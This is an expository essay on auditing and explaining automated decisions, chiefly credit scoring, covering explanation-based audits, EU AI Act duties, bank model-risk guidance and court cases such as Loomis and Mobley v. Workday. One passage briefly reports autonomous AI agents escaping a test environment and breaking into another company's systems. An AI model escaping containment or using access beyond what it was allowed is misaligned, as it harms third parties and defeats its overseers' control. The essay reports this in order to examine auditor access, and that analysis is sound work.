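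An auditor could not read applicant 1272's list of three changes in this way, because the network isn't linear and IBM's software favoured changing only a few inputs. A short list is convenient for a customer, but for this audit the auditor needs the exact nearest point, however many inputs it changes.

Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor gives a range for each input, and the model nearly always makes the same decision when every input falls within its range. In the worst case, a truthful anchor covers only applications whose outcome the auditor could already have worked out. She then has to learn the whole linear model, and the number of queries grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where d is the number of inputs. But in an experiment on census income data, typical anchors let the auditor reach a lower error with less than half as many queries. Each anchor gave her up to 30 extra labelled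 examples without another query.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. An auditor checking whether the tree uses postcode looks for it on that path. If it isn't there, she changes some other input to reach a new branch and looks again. At worst she has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues found that she usually finishes much sooner. On credit-default data, this method needed an average of 54 queries to find that a tree with 1,030 nodes used the applicant's sex, while random testing needed 905.

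The reduction in queries depends on the lender's honesty. If the lender answers every query with a model other than the one it uses on real applicants, the auditor can't tell from the answers. If its decisions are real but its explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. By the bound in *XAudit*, estimating an anchor's reliability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples, whereas the test without explanations needed 299 pairs. *XAudit* sensibly advises auditors who expect false anchors to do without them.

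### Whether anyone can check the explanations themselves

A consumer group usually can't submit invented applications to a bank, but it can collect letters from refused and approved customers and look for contradictions between the explanations and the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many cases that would take.

Here, a local explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. An example is "We refuse people with a risk estimate below 66 and fewer than 18 accounts." The two limits define the region, and the rule is to refuse everyone in it. The explanation's local loss is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of all explanations whose local loss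 is at least γ.

The auditor works from a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each. Unlike the auditor in *XAudit*, she can't choose the cases, but she doesn't have to assume that the explanations are honest, because she is testing whether they are.

To check one explanation, an auditor needs other cases from the same region. If the region covers a share λ of all applicants, a pool of n cases will contain about nλ cases from that region. For a region that covers one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 5,000 cases contains half a case on average, and the auditor would need a pool of about 200,000 to expect 20.

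She might hope to combine weak evidence from thousands of regions instead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out as a general solution by constructing models for which a handful of cases from each region gives no information about whether the explanations are accurate. They prove that for any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations that will give her a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if she has no more than

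c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here λ is the share covered by the smallest region, ε is the larger of her two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this is close to c₀/(ελ), so halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of cases she needs. The theorem assumes that λ is small compared with her tolerances and, roughly, that at least one input varies continuously. They also describe a method that works once the number of cases is large enough, and the requirement again grows in proportion to 1/λ.

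The region that an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In an artificial example with cases spread over three nested spheres, a linear explanation for a case on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1 − d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 23 inputs, the number in FICO's data, that limit is about one case in 31 billion.

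The lower bound describes the worst case, and real borrowers don't lie on nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check anchors on tabular data with few inputs. SHAP, one of the attribution methods in the fraud studies, falls outside their results because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. That hardly helps the consumer group, because without a region or a rule it has nothing to compare with its other cases. A US refusal notice that only lists four reasons leaves the group with the same problem.

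An auditor who can submit her own applications avoids much of this difficulty, because she can invent as many as she likes inside the region. She must still watch for explanations that match the decisions but mislead in some other way, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's test isn't designed to catch. But they make a strong case that outsiders can't verify explanations of complicated models just by collecting them, and that somebody needs deeper access.

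### Explanations aimed at the suspected misconduct

Even a regulator with full access can't take in a model with hundreds of inputs at once, so she needs a summary. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that the summary that captures as much of the model's behaviour as possible is usually the wrong one for a regulator.

They describe a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between minority and other applicants. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables, S. She can dictate the coefficients in that regression, and the lender then does as it likes with the rest of the model. The final model is

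f(x) = x_S·β + r(x)

where the regulator sets β and the lender chooses the remainder, r. Her choice of S therefore determines which part of the model she controls.

A summary of a model's average behaviour uses the variables that best predict its scores. For a regulator worried about disparities, the most useful variables are those that best predict who belongs to the minority group. In one hiring example, a manager scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their employment. Degrees vary more among applicants and so account for more of the variation in scores, but men and women differ in their employment gaps. If a company looked only at how degrees affect the scores, the manager could still penalise gaps as heavily as before.

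Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables, from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They inferred minority status from names and locations, and simulated the lender and the regulator.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple, fully transparent model | about 3.5 points |
| Complex model, summary of average behaviour | 0.9 points |
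| Complex model, summary aimed at disparities | close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting repayment than the complex ones. According to their theory, a regulator should insist on a simple model only when her disagreement with the lender is harder to summarise than her ideal model.

Two regulators may therefore need different explanations of the same model. A regulator concerned with financial stability would look for variables whose meaning changes in a recession. In another of their examples, having a home equity line of credit is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a downturn. A summary built around group membership could miss this change.

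The argument assumes that the regulator knows the statistical pattern of borrowers and repayments, receives a truthful summary of the model, and knows what she suspects. If she looks only for racial disparities, she may miss a model that treats older people unfairly. A general summary is still a reasonable starting point when she has no particular suspicion, but once she has one, she should ask for the evidence that bears on it and not accept whatever chart the lender's software produces by default.

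### Documentation and logs under the AI Act

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must contain enough information for authorities to assess whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises them as design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Annex IV also requires the origin of the training data, the reasons for the main design choices, and signed and dated test reports. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps" to use a simplified form.

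An examiner could use this file to check a suspicion like the 61-month one, because it shows how the developer filled gaps in the data and whether the test data shared the same fault. An applicant would find almost nothing in it about her own refusal.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A credit-scoring system could therefore keep logs that satisfy Article 12 without storing a separate explanation for each applicant. Developers and deploying organisations generally have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, a minimum much shorter than CK's dispute over her phone contract. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

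Both articles, like the Act's other postponed duties, apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. An auditor also needs a standard to test against, and most of the official ones don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

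To test for bias, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. Article 4a allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not work. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deploying organisations. But no other party may receive or access the data, so an outside auditor might see only the lender's totals for each group, with no way to check the records behind them.

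### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors were examining models long before the AI Act. They are concerned with model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The main US guidance dated from 2011 and called for people independent of a model's developers to challenge its assumptions and test its results.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The new version is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so a machine-learning credit score is still covered. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul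 Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance is risk-based, so a bank should put more effort into checking a model that decides thousands of mortgages than one that forecasts demand for cash machines. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* points out that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Examiners can still inspect a bank's models and records because statute gives them that power.

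In a 2025 paper on managing AI explanations, the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, observed that many existing rules on model risk assume a bank can explain its models. It noted that the most complex models are difficult to explain and that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks add safeguards such as close monitoring, good data governance and human oversight. Supervisors could also limit where banks use complex AI in models for calculating their capital.

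This is a reasonable position for a supervisor who mainly wants to know whether the bank will stay solvent. She can compare predicted defaults with actual ones every quarter, and a model that keeps getting them right may deserve some trust even if nobody can fully explain it. A refused applicant can't make that comparison, and she couldn't tell from good average performance whether the lender had used the wrong debt figure in her case.

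### Access by contract and access by law

An outside auditor generally sees only what the company has agreed to show her. Goyal and colleagues describe a case, unrelated to lending, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

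The type of access matters most when the company might cheat. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. Auditing tools given only the final yes or no did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. They did better when also given the model's score, and better still with access to its internal layers, which are harder to fake consistently. A contract that offers unlimited queries but only final decisions may therefore let auditors measure approval rates but not find out whether the answers are genuine.

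Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data, whether or not the company agrees. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Article 77, as adopted in 2024, also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, request documentation they need for their work.

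The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for some other systems. It can ask for information informally or by a binding decision. A company may ignore an informal request, but it risks a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information.

Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes a similar division in GDPR scholarship, where individuals get meaningful information about decisions while regulators and experts get deeper access. Some of the scholars it reviews warn that this works only if regulators have the expertise to examine what they receive. Under the AI Act, authorities already have their enforcement powers, but developers of credit-scoring systems don't have to produce the technical documentation until December 2027. Until then, a supervisor who wants to examine a lender's model will mostly have to rely on older powers under banking and data protection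 law.

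## What courts need explained

A court usually sees an automated decision long after it took effect, and only because somebody disputes it. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer asks how the car interpreted its inputs, and the passenger may only need to know that the crash saved a life. A court asks who is responsible for the damage and which rules produced the decision.

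In a dispute over a refused loan, a court may ask who was responsible, what happened at the time, whether the lender gave its real reasons and whether the rule it applied was lawful. Courts need different information to decide whether to admit a score as evidence, whether to uphold an official decision and who must pay for harm.

### Reconstructing a past decision

A feature attribution can show which inputs lowered an applicant's score, but not who set the cut-off or whether a clerk could have departed from it. To establish those facts, a court needs a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, output, human steps and reasons so that someone can reconstruct the decision.

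Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March. Its file lists her debts as $9,000, although she has repaid $5,000 of that. She sues. By the time a judge hears the case, the lender has retrained its model and lowered the cut-off from 620 to 600.

| Model | Score with $9,000 of debt | Score with $4,000 of debt |
|---|---|---|
| March model, cut-off 620 | 612, refuse | 627, approve |
| Current model, cut-off 600 | 631, approve | 640, approve |

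The March model shows that she was refused the loan because of the wrong debt figure. If the lender has kept only the current model, it can truthfully tell the judge that correcting the debt makes no difference to the result. If the lender has lost the old cut-off, it would wrongly look as though a clerk had refused an applicant who passed, because a score of 612 is above today's cut-off.

Running explanation software on the current model would not help either, because that model was not used to assess her in March. An attribution stored in March would be better evidence, but nobody could test its fidelity without the March model. Neither model can show whether a clerk read the file before refusing her. A note the clerk made that day is better evidence than reasons the lender's lawyers write a year later.

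The organisation that has to answer to the court may not hold the evidence needed to explain the decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who bears the legal duty, but that someone else often holds the evidence. Several companies can control the chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that produces a decision. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

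A lender in that position would have the applicant's file and the 612, and would have to ask its supplier for the rest. The lender can require the supplier, by contract, to keep old versions and make them available. If nobody has saved a version by the time a dispute begins, neither a contract nor a court order can recover it.

### Admitting a score as evidence

What a court needs to know about a score depends on what a party wants to prove with it. If the applicant offers her score of 612 to show what the lender's system produced in March, the judge mainly needs to know that the record is genuine. If the lender offers it to show that she was a bad risk, the score serves the same purpose as an expert's opinion, so the judge needs to know how often the model is wrong, whether anyone tested it on people like her, and whether the lender gave it accurate data.

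In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a human expert's testimony to help the court, rest on enough facts or data, and apply reliable methods properly. A party could try to avoid these requirements by submitting a computer's output without an expert to vouch for it. Proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence if a human witness giving that evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

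The proposal has stalled. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments after the proposal was published in 2025, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the draft overly broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. That worry is plausible because litigants may take a rule on admitting machine output without an expert to mean that they don't need one.

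The committee declined to advance the draft in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, according to Proskauer, the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference with technical experts on 15 October. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the project. For now, judges have to rely on the existing rules.

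### Reviewing an official decision

A court that reviews a decision by a public body or a lower court asks whether the affected person had a fair chance to challenge it and whether the decision-maker used its power lawfully. Courts have disagreed about how much of an algorithm they need to see to answer these questions.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a person's details with data about groups of offenders. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.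 The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, and gave Loomis two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis and the judge had the same report. It contained bar charts of the three scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including how many times police had arrested him (12). Neither could see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret.

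In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that this satisfied due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the federal test for expert evidence, but the court didn't consider that argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

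The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not rely on it alone to decide whether the offender can safely stay in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also include warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies raise questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

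These protections would help someone whose arrest count was wrong, but not someone whose score COMPAS had miscalculated from the right answers. The court also didn't know the rule it was reviewing. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court upheld the use of gender without settling which was true, on the grounds that including gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject, which she called a mistake.

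The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the scores had carried little or no weight. But this can't be tested, because the judge can't repeat the original decision without having seen the scores. According to the transcript from the day of sentencing, the judge gave the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment together as the reasons for ruling out probation. Independent reasons show that a judge could have reached the same sentence without the score, but they don't show that the score had no effect.

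In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas was less willing to accept a secret calculation. The case concerned EVAAS, a system that the software company SAS ran for Houston's schools. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2, a raw score of −4.02 gives −2.01 and the lowest rating, but −3.98 gives −1.99 and the next rating up. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

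Teachers received a general description of the method, guidance on reading their reports and a list of the students whose results counted towards their score. They didn't get the code, the full calculations or the test data for everyone else in the comparison. The district had no access to the code either, and never checked the scores it received. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

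When the district found a mistake, it didn't correct the score promptly. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying SAS to rerun the whole district's analysis, which could change every other teacher's result. The court took this to mean that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind all the other scores.

The Texas court relied on an earlier case in which the federal aviation agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but the appeal court held that due process also required an opportunity to test the samples. The Texas court thought the teachers were in the same position, because they had a description of the method but no means of checking the result. Overwriting the model version behind a contested decision has much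 the same effect as destroying the samples, because nobody can then check the result.

The court didn't want to make SAS publish its trade secrets. It reasoned that if a public body can't treat its employees fairly while using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the secrets protected. The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim before trial but did not make a final judgment on it. It did dismiss their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and a denial of equal protection, since a public body may lawfully use an imprecise tool. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported the settlement that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them.

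The two courts may have differed partly because the scores played different roles. The Wisconsin court thought COMPAS had hardly mattered, whereas Houston had built its dismissal policy around EVAAS. The courts also tested the scores' influence differently. Houston claimed that a hearing officer could ignore the score, but the Texas court checked this against the district's written targets and didn't believe it. That seems a better way to find out how much a score matters than asking the decision-maker afterwards.

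Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went furthest in two 2019 rulings, no. 2270 in April and no. 8472 in December. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts nationwide after a 2015 school reform. Some teachers ended up in distant provinces they hadn't asked for, while colleagues with weaker claims got the places they wanted. The teachers learned their assignments but not how the algorithm had produced them.

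The Council did not object to automation itself. It held that an algorithm used in this way is a legal rule in mathematical form, so citizens must be able to know it and judges must be able to review it in full. Both groups must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it treats as relevant and how it ranks priorities. The ministry must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. The procedure was invalid because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. The December ruling added that software suppliers can't claim confidentiality once they have provided their tools to a public authority, and that an official must be able to check the result and overrule it.

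| Case | What the affected person received | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Scores, questions and answers, but no weights | A chance to dispute them, warnings to the judge and independent reasons |
| Houston teachers | A general description, the score and a list of students | A means of verifying the score, or an end to dismissals based on it |
| Italian teachers | The post allocated | A rule that citizens can understand and a judge can fully review |

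The Italian standard suits an algorithm that allocates posts by rank and preference, because people wrote its rules and can state them in words. A neural network has no such written rules. A public body could explain the network's purpose, data and cut-off, but might never be able to state the complete rule it applies. Taken literally, the standard would bar some models from public decisions. The EU Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets in CK's case doesn't solve this problem, because there is no complete rule to disclose, even to a judge.

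### Assigning liability

A claim for damages requires evidence about cause and responsibility. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. They allege that its screening tools are more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over forty. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

The court has to establish whether a Workday tool assessed each applicant, whether the assessment affected the result, and whether Workday or the employer should be held responsible. A list of the tool's most important inputs would not answer any of these questions.

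*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused the applicants two important kinds of evidence. They can't have Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers selected the test data in order to give legal advice. They also can't get the employers' applicant data from Workday, because the company has no right to demand it from its customers. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that, under Workday's standard contract, the customer owns its content. But some of the employers had told the applicants to ask Workday. Jankov and Piernot describe a similar problem, but here the party in court is the supplier and the missing records belong to its customers.

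The applicants won access to reports on Workday's own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so these documents may show what the company knew about differences between groups.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the tests are privileged. The advice makes sense for the companies, but it may keep courts from seeing the most informative test of a system.

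The case has continued despite these gaps. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge let claims under California law proceed in June. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal over the claim that its tools disadvantage older applicants, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended the disadvantage.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age claim. Workday also says that employers switch the features on, configure them and make the decisions, so a court could only judge responsibility job by job. It adds that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained don't include it. The judge will hear Workday's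 arguments on 9 March 2027.

The applicants' lawsuit against Workday shows why individual outcomes are poor evidence of cause. Workday says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But suppose employers interview 2 of every 100 older applicants without the feature and 1 of every 100 with it. The feature would halve an older applicant's chance of an interview, yet with or without it, at least 98 of every 100 would not get one. To detect the difference, a court would need to know each applicant's age, whether a feature scored the application, what the recruiter saw and who rejected it. Many of those records, if anyone kept them, belong to employers that the applicants haven't sued.

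## Where the parties' goals conflict

The applicants suing Workday could hire an expert to interpret its bias tests, so the technical content need not be a barrier. But Workday could lose money if the tests helped the applicants' case.

The parties often need different explanations without having conflicting interests. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the detail a developer wants may overwhelm a customer, while a version simple enough for the customer may not satisfy a regulator. An organisation can solve this by writing a separate document for each reader, since none of them loses anything when the others get a suitable one. Interests conflict when information that helps one party harms another. Separate documents don't help then, because the party that would be harmed objects to what someone would learn.

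*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. Weller lists eight purposes of transparency and considers six of them broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful. These six include debugging a system, letting someone challenge a credit decision and tracing what went wrong after a crash. The other two are making users comfortable enough to keep using a system and leading them to act, for example to buy a product. In both cases the user is the audience, but the organisation that deploys the system benefits.

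An explanation may not need any content to win people's agreement. Weller recounts a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did, but so did 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue. Weller worries that organisations could soothe users with equally empty explanations. However, letting someone go first at a photocopier is a small favour, and people may read the reasons for a refused loan more carefully.

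Weller also considers what would happen if everyone could see all the code and data behind a tool like COMPAS. People could game it, companies would have less reason to develop such tools, and the data could expose private information. A single explanation can also cause each of these problems on a smaller scale.

### What one counterfactual gives away

Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual such as "with an income above $3,000, you would have been approved" reveals the lender's income threshold. If the model is linear, one counterfactual can reveal the entire decision rule. The auditor in *XAudit* used the nearest counterfactual to check whether a model relied on postcodes, and a competitor could use the same counterfactual to copy the model's decisions.

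Suppose the lender approves an applicant when w·x ≥ c, where x is the applicant's data, w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum of her inputs. When the lender refuses an applicant, it tells her x′, the nearest data it would have approved, measured by straight-line distance with every input free to vary. Call the change d = x′ − x.

The point x′ must lie on the boundary, so w·x′ = c. If it scored any higher, a slightly smaller change would also have led to approval, and x′ wouldn't be the nearest approved point.

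As in the auditor's test, the change d points in the same direction as the weights w, because any movement parallel to the boundary would make d longer without raising the score. So d = t·w for some positive number t.

Together these facts give the rule for every other applicant z:

w·z ≥ c exactly when d·z ≥ d·x′

The applicant knows everything on the right-hand side. She knows x from her own file and x′ from the letter, and she gets d by subtracting one from the other.

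Take the weights from the earlier example, 2 for income, −2 for debt and 1 for postcode, with a cut-off of 1. An applicant with the standardised values (0.5, 1.0, 0.2) scores −0.8, which is 1.8 short. The nearest approval is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), so d is (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) and d·x′ is 0.2. She can now work out that the lender approves anyone for whom

0.4 × income − 0.4 × debt + 0.2 × postcode ≥ 0.2

Multiplying everything by five gives the lender's own weights and cut-off. She couldn't know the factor was five, but the decisions don't depend on it.

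Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model when distance is measured in a straight line or by any other smooth measure. The result also covers logistic regression, because a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the weighted sum. It assumes that the counterfactual is exact and that inputs can take any value, but some real inputs, such as an applicant's number of accounts, must be whole numbers.

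Less exact explanations reveal less:

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Postcode | What a recipient can work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest by straight-line distance | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | The whole boundary |
| Smallest total change | +0.9 | 0 | 0 | One point on the boundary, and that no input has a larger weight than income |
| First row, rounded to the nearest half | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Roughly that income and debt matter |

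The second row measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes. At least one of the nearest counterfactuals then always changes only a single input with the largest weight, and the letter reveals little about the other inputs. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 well-chosen queries can still recover the boundary when there are p inputs. For the 23 inputs in FICO's data, that would be 24 queries. If the lender builds a known safety margin into each counterfactual, a copier also needs p + 1 ordinary decisions.

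Rounding moves the counterfactual off the boundary and changes its direction. The rounded advice would still get this applicant approved, since it adds 2.0 to her score and she needs 1.8. But it no longer includes the postcode, which the auditor wanted to know about. A lender that makes an explanation less precise to hide details from competitors also hides them from an auditor who gets the same explanation.

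Using a more complicated model does not make copying impossible either. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows how the error in a copied model depends on the number of counterfactuals, including for one common type of neural network. Its copying method needs only counterfactuals that lie reasonably close to the decision boundary.

A lender's secrecy argument can justify limiting who gets exact figures, but not withholding them from everyone. For this reason, the Court of Justice ruled in CK's case that disputed trade secrets should go to an authority or court. A short letter to one applicant also poses little threat to a lender, which can limit how many queries anyone makes.

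A company may even choose to give up much of its secrecy. In March 2026 the German credit bureau Schufa announced a score that uses 12 criteria, down from about 100, and that consumers are supposed to be able to follow. But Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that journalists at NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other models still in use alongside it, including a separate mortgage score. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) describes consumer advocates as disappointed. Someone refused a mortgage could understand exactly how the new score was calculated and still not know the mortgage score that counted against her.

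German courts haven't settled how much Schufa has to disclose. In October the Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases about Schufa's explanations, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

### Better borrowers and better-looking ones

Lenders also fear that applicants will use explanations to manipulate their scores. Suppose a lender tells two applicants that they owe too much on their credit cards. One pays off the debt, and the other moves it to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau. Both scores rise, but only the first applicant has become a safer borrower.

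Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make this distinction precise. They assume that a person with data x, facing a decision rule f, picks the action a that makes

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

as large as possible. The first term is the benefit of the new decision and the second is the cost of the action. If approval is worth $400 to an applicant, paying off the debt costs her $300 in things she can't buy, and moving it costs $50, she will move it. If the lender checked for hidden debts and raised the cost of moving them above $300, she would do better to pay.

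Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on what happens to the true outcome, Y, which here is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

E stands for the average. If 70% of applicants would repay before learning the rule and 76% would afterwards, I(f) is 0.06 and the rule encourages improvement. If they all only moved their debts around, the share would still be 70% and I(f) would be zero, which counts as gaming.

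It is hard to tell in advance whether a rule will lead people to improve or only to change what it measures. In Miller and colleagues' example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers simply tend to contribute. The company's past records could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover what causes what, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering causes. A lender that has only records of old loans may be unable to discover them.

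Checking that every input is a cause of repayment wouldn't settle the matter either. A clean payment record might not itself make someone a safer borrower, but the easiest way to get one may be to keep to a budget, which does make them safer.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes recommending changes that would improve the outcome as well as the prediction. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) choose the decision rule and the counterfactuals together, assuming that applicants will respond to them. Finding the best set of counterfactuals is NP-hard even for a fixed rule, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, but their approximate methods achieved higher utility than several alternatives on real lending and credit card data. They also added a constraint that makes the explanations more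 varied, to give people across the whole population a reason to improve.

This work suggests a good answer to the fear of gaming. A lender has no reason to hide advice that makes people safer borrowers, and it can verify the inputs that are easy to fake. It should also be careful about what it calls gaming, since Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word usually reflects the system operator's point of view. For example, a reliable borrower with few credit accounts might open another one just to raise her score. Her chance of repaying stays the same, so she is gaming the system by their definition, but the lender now classifies her correctly.

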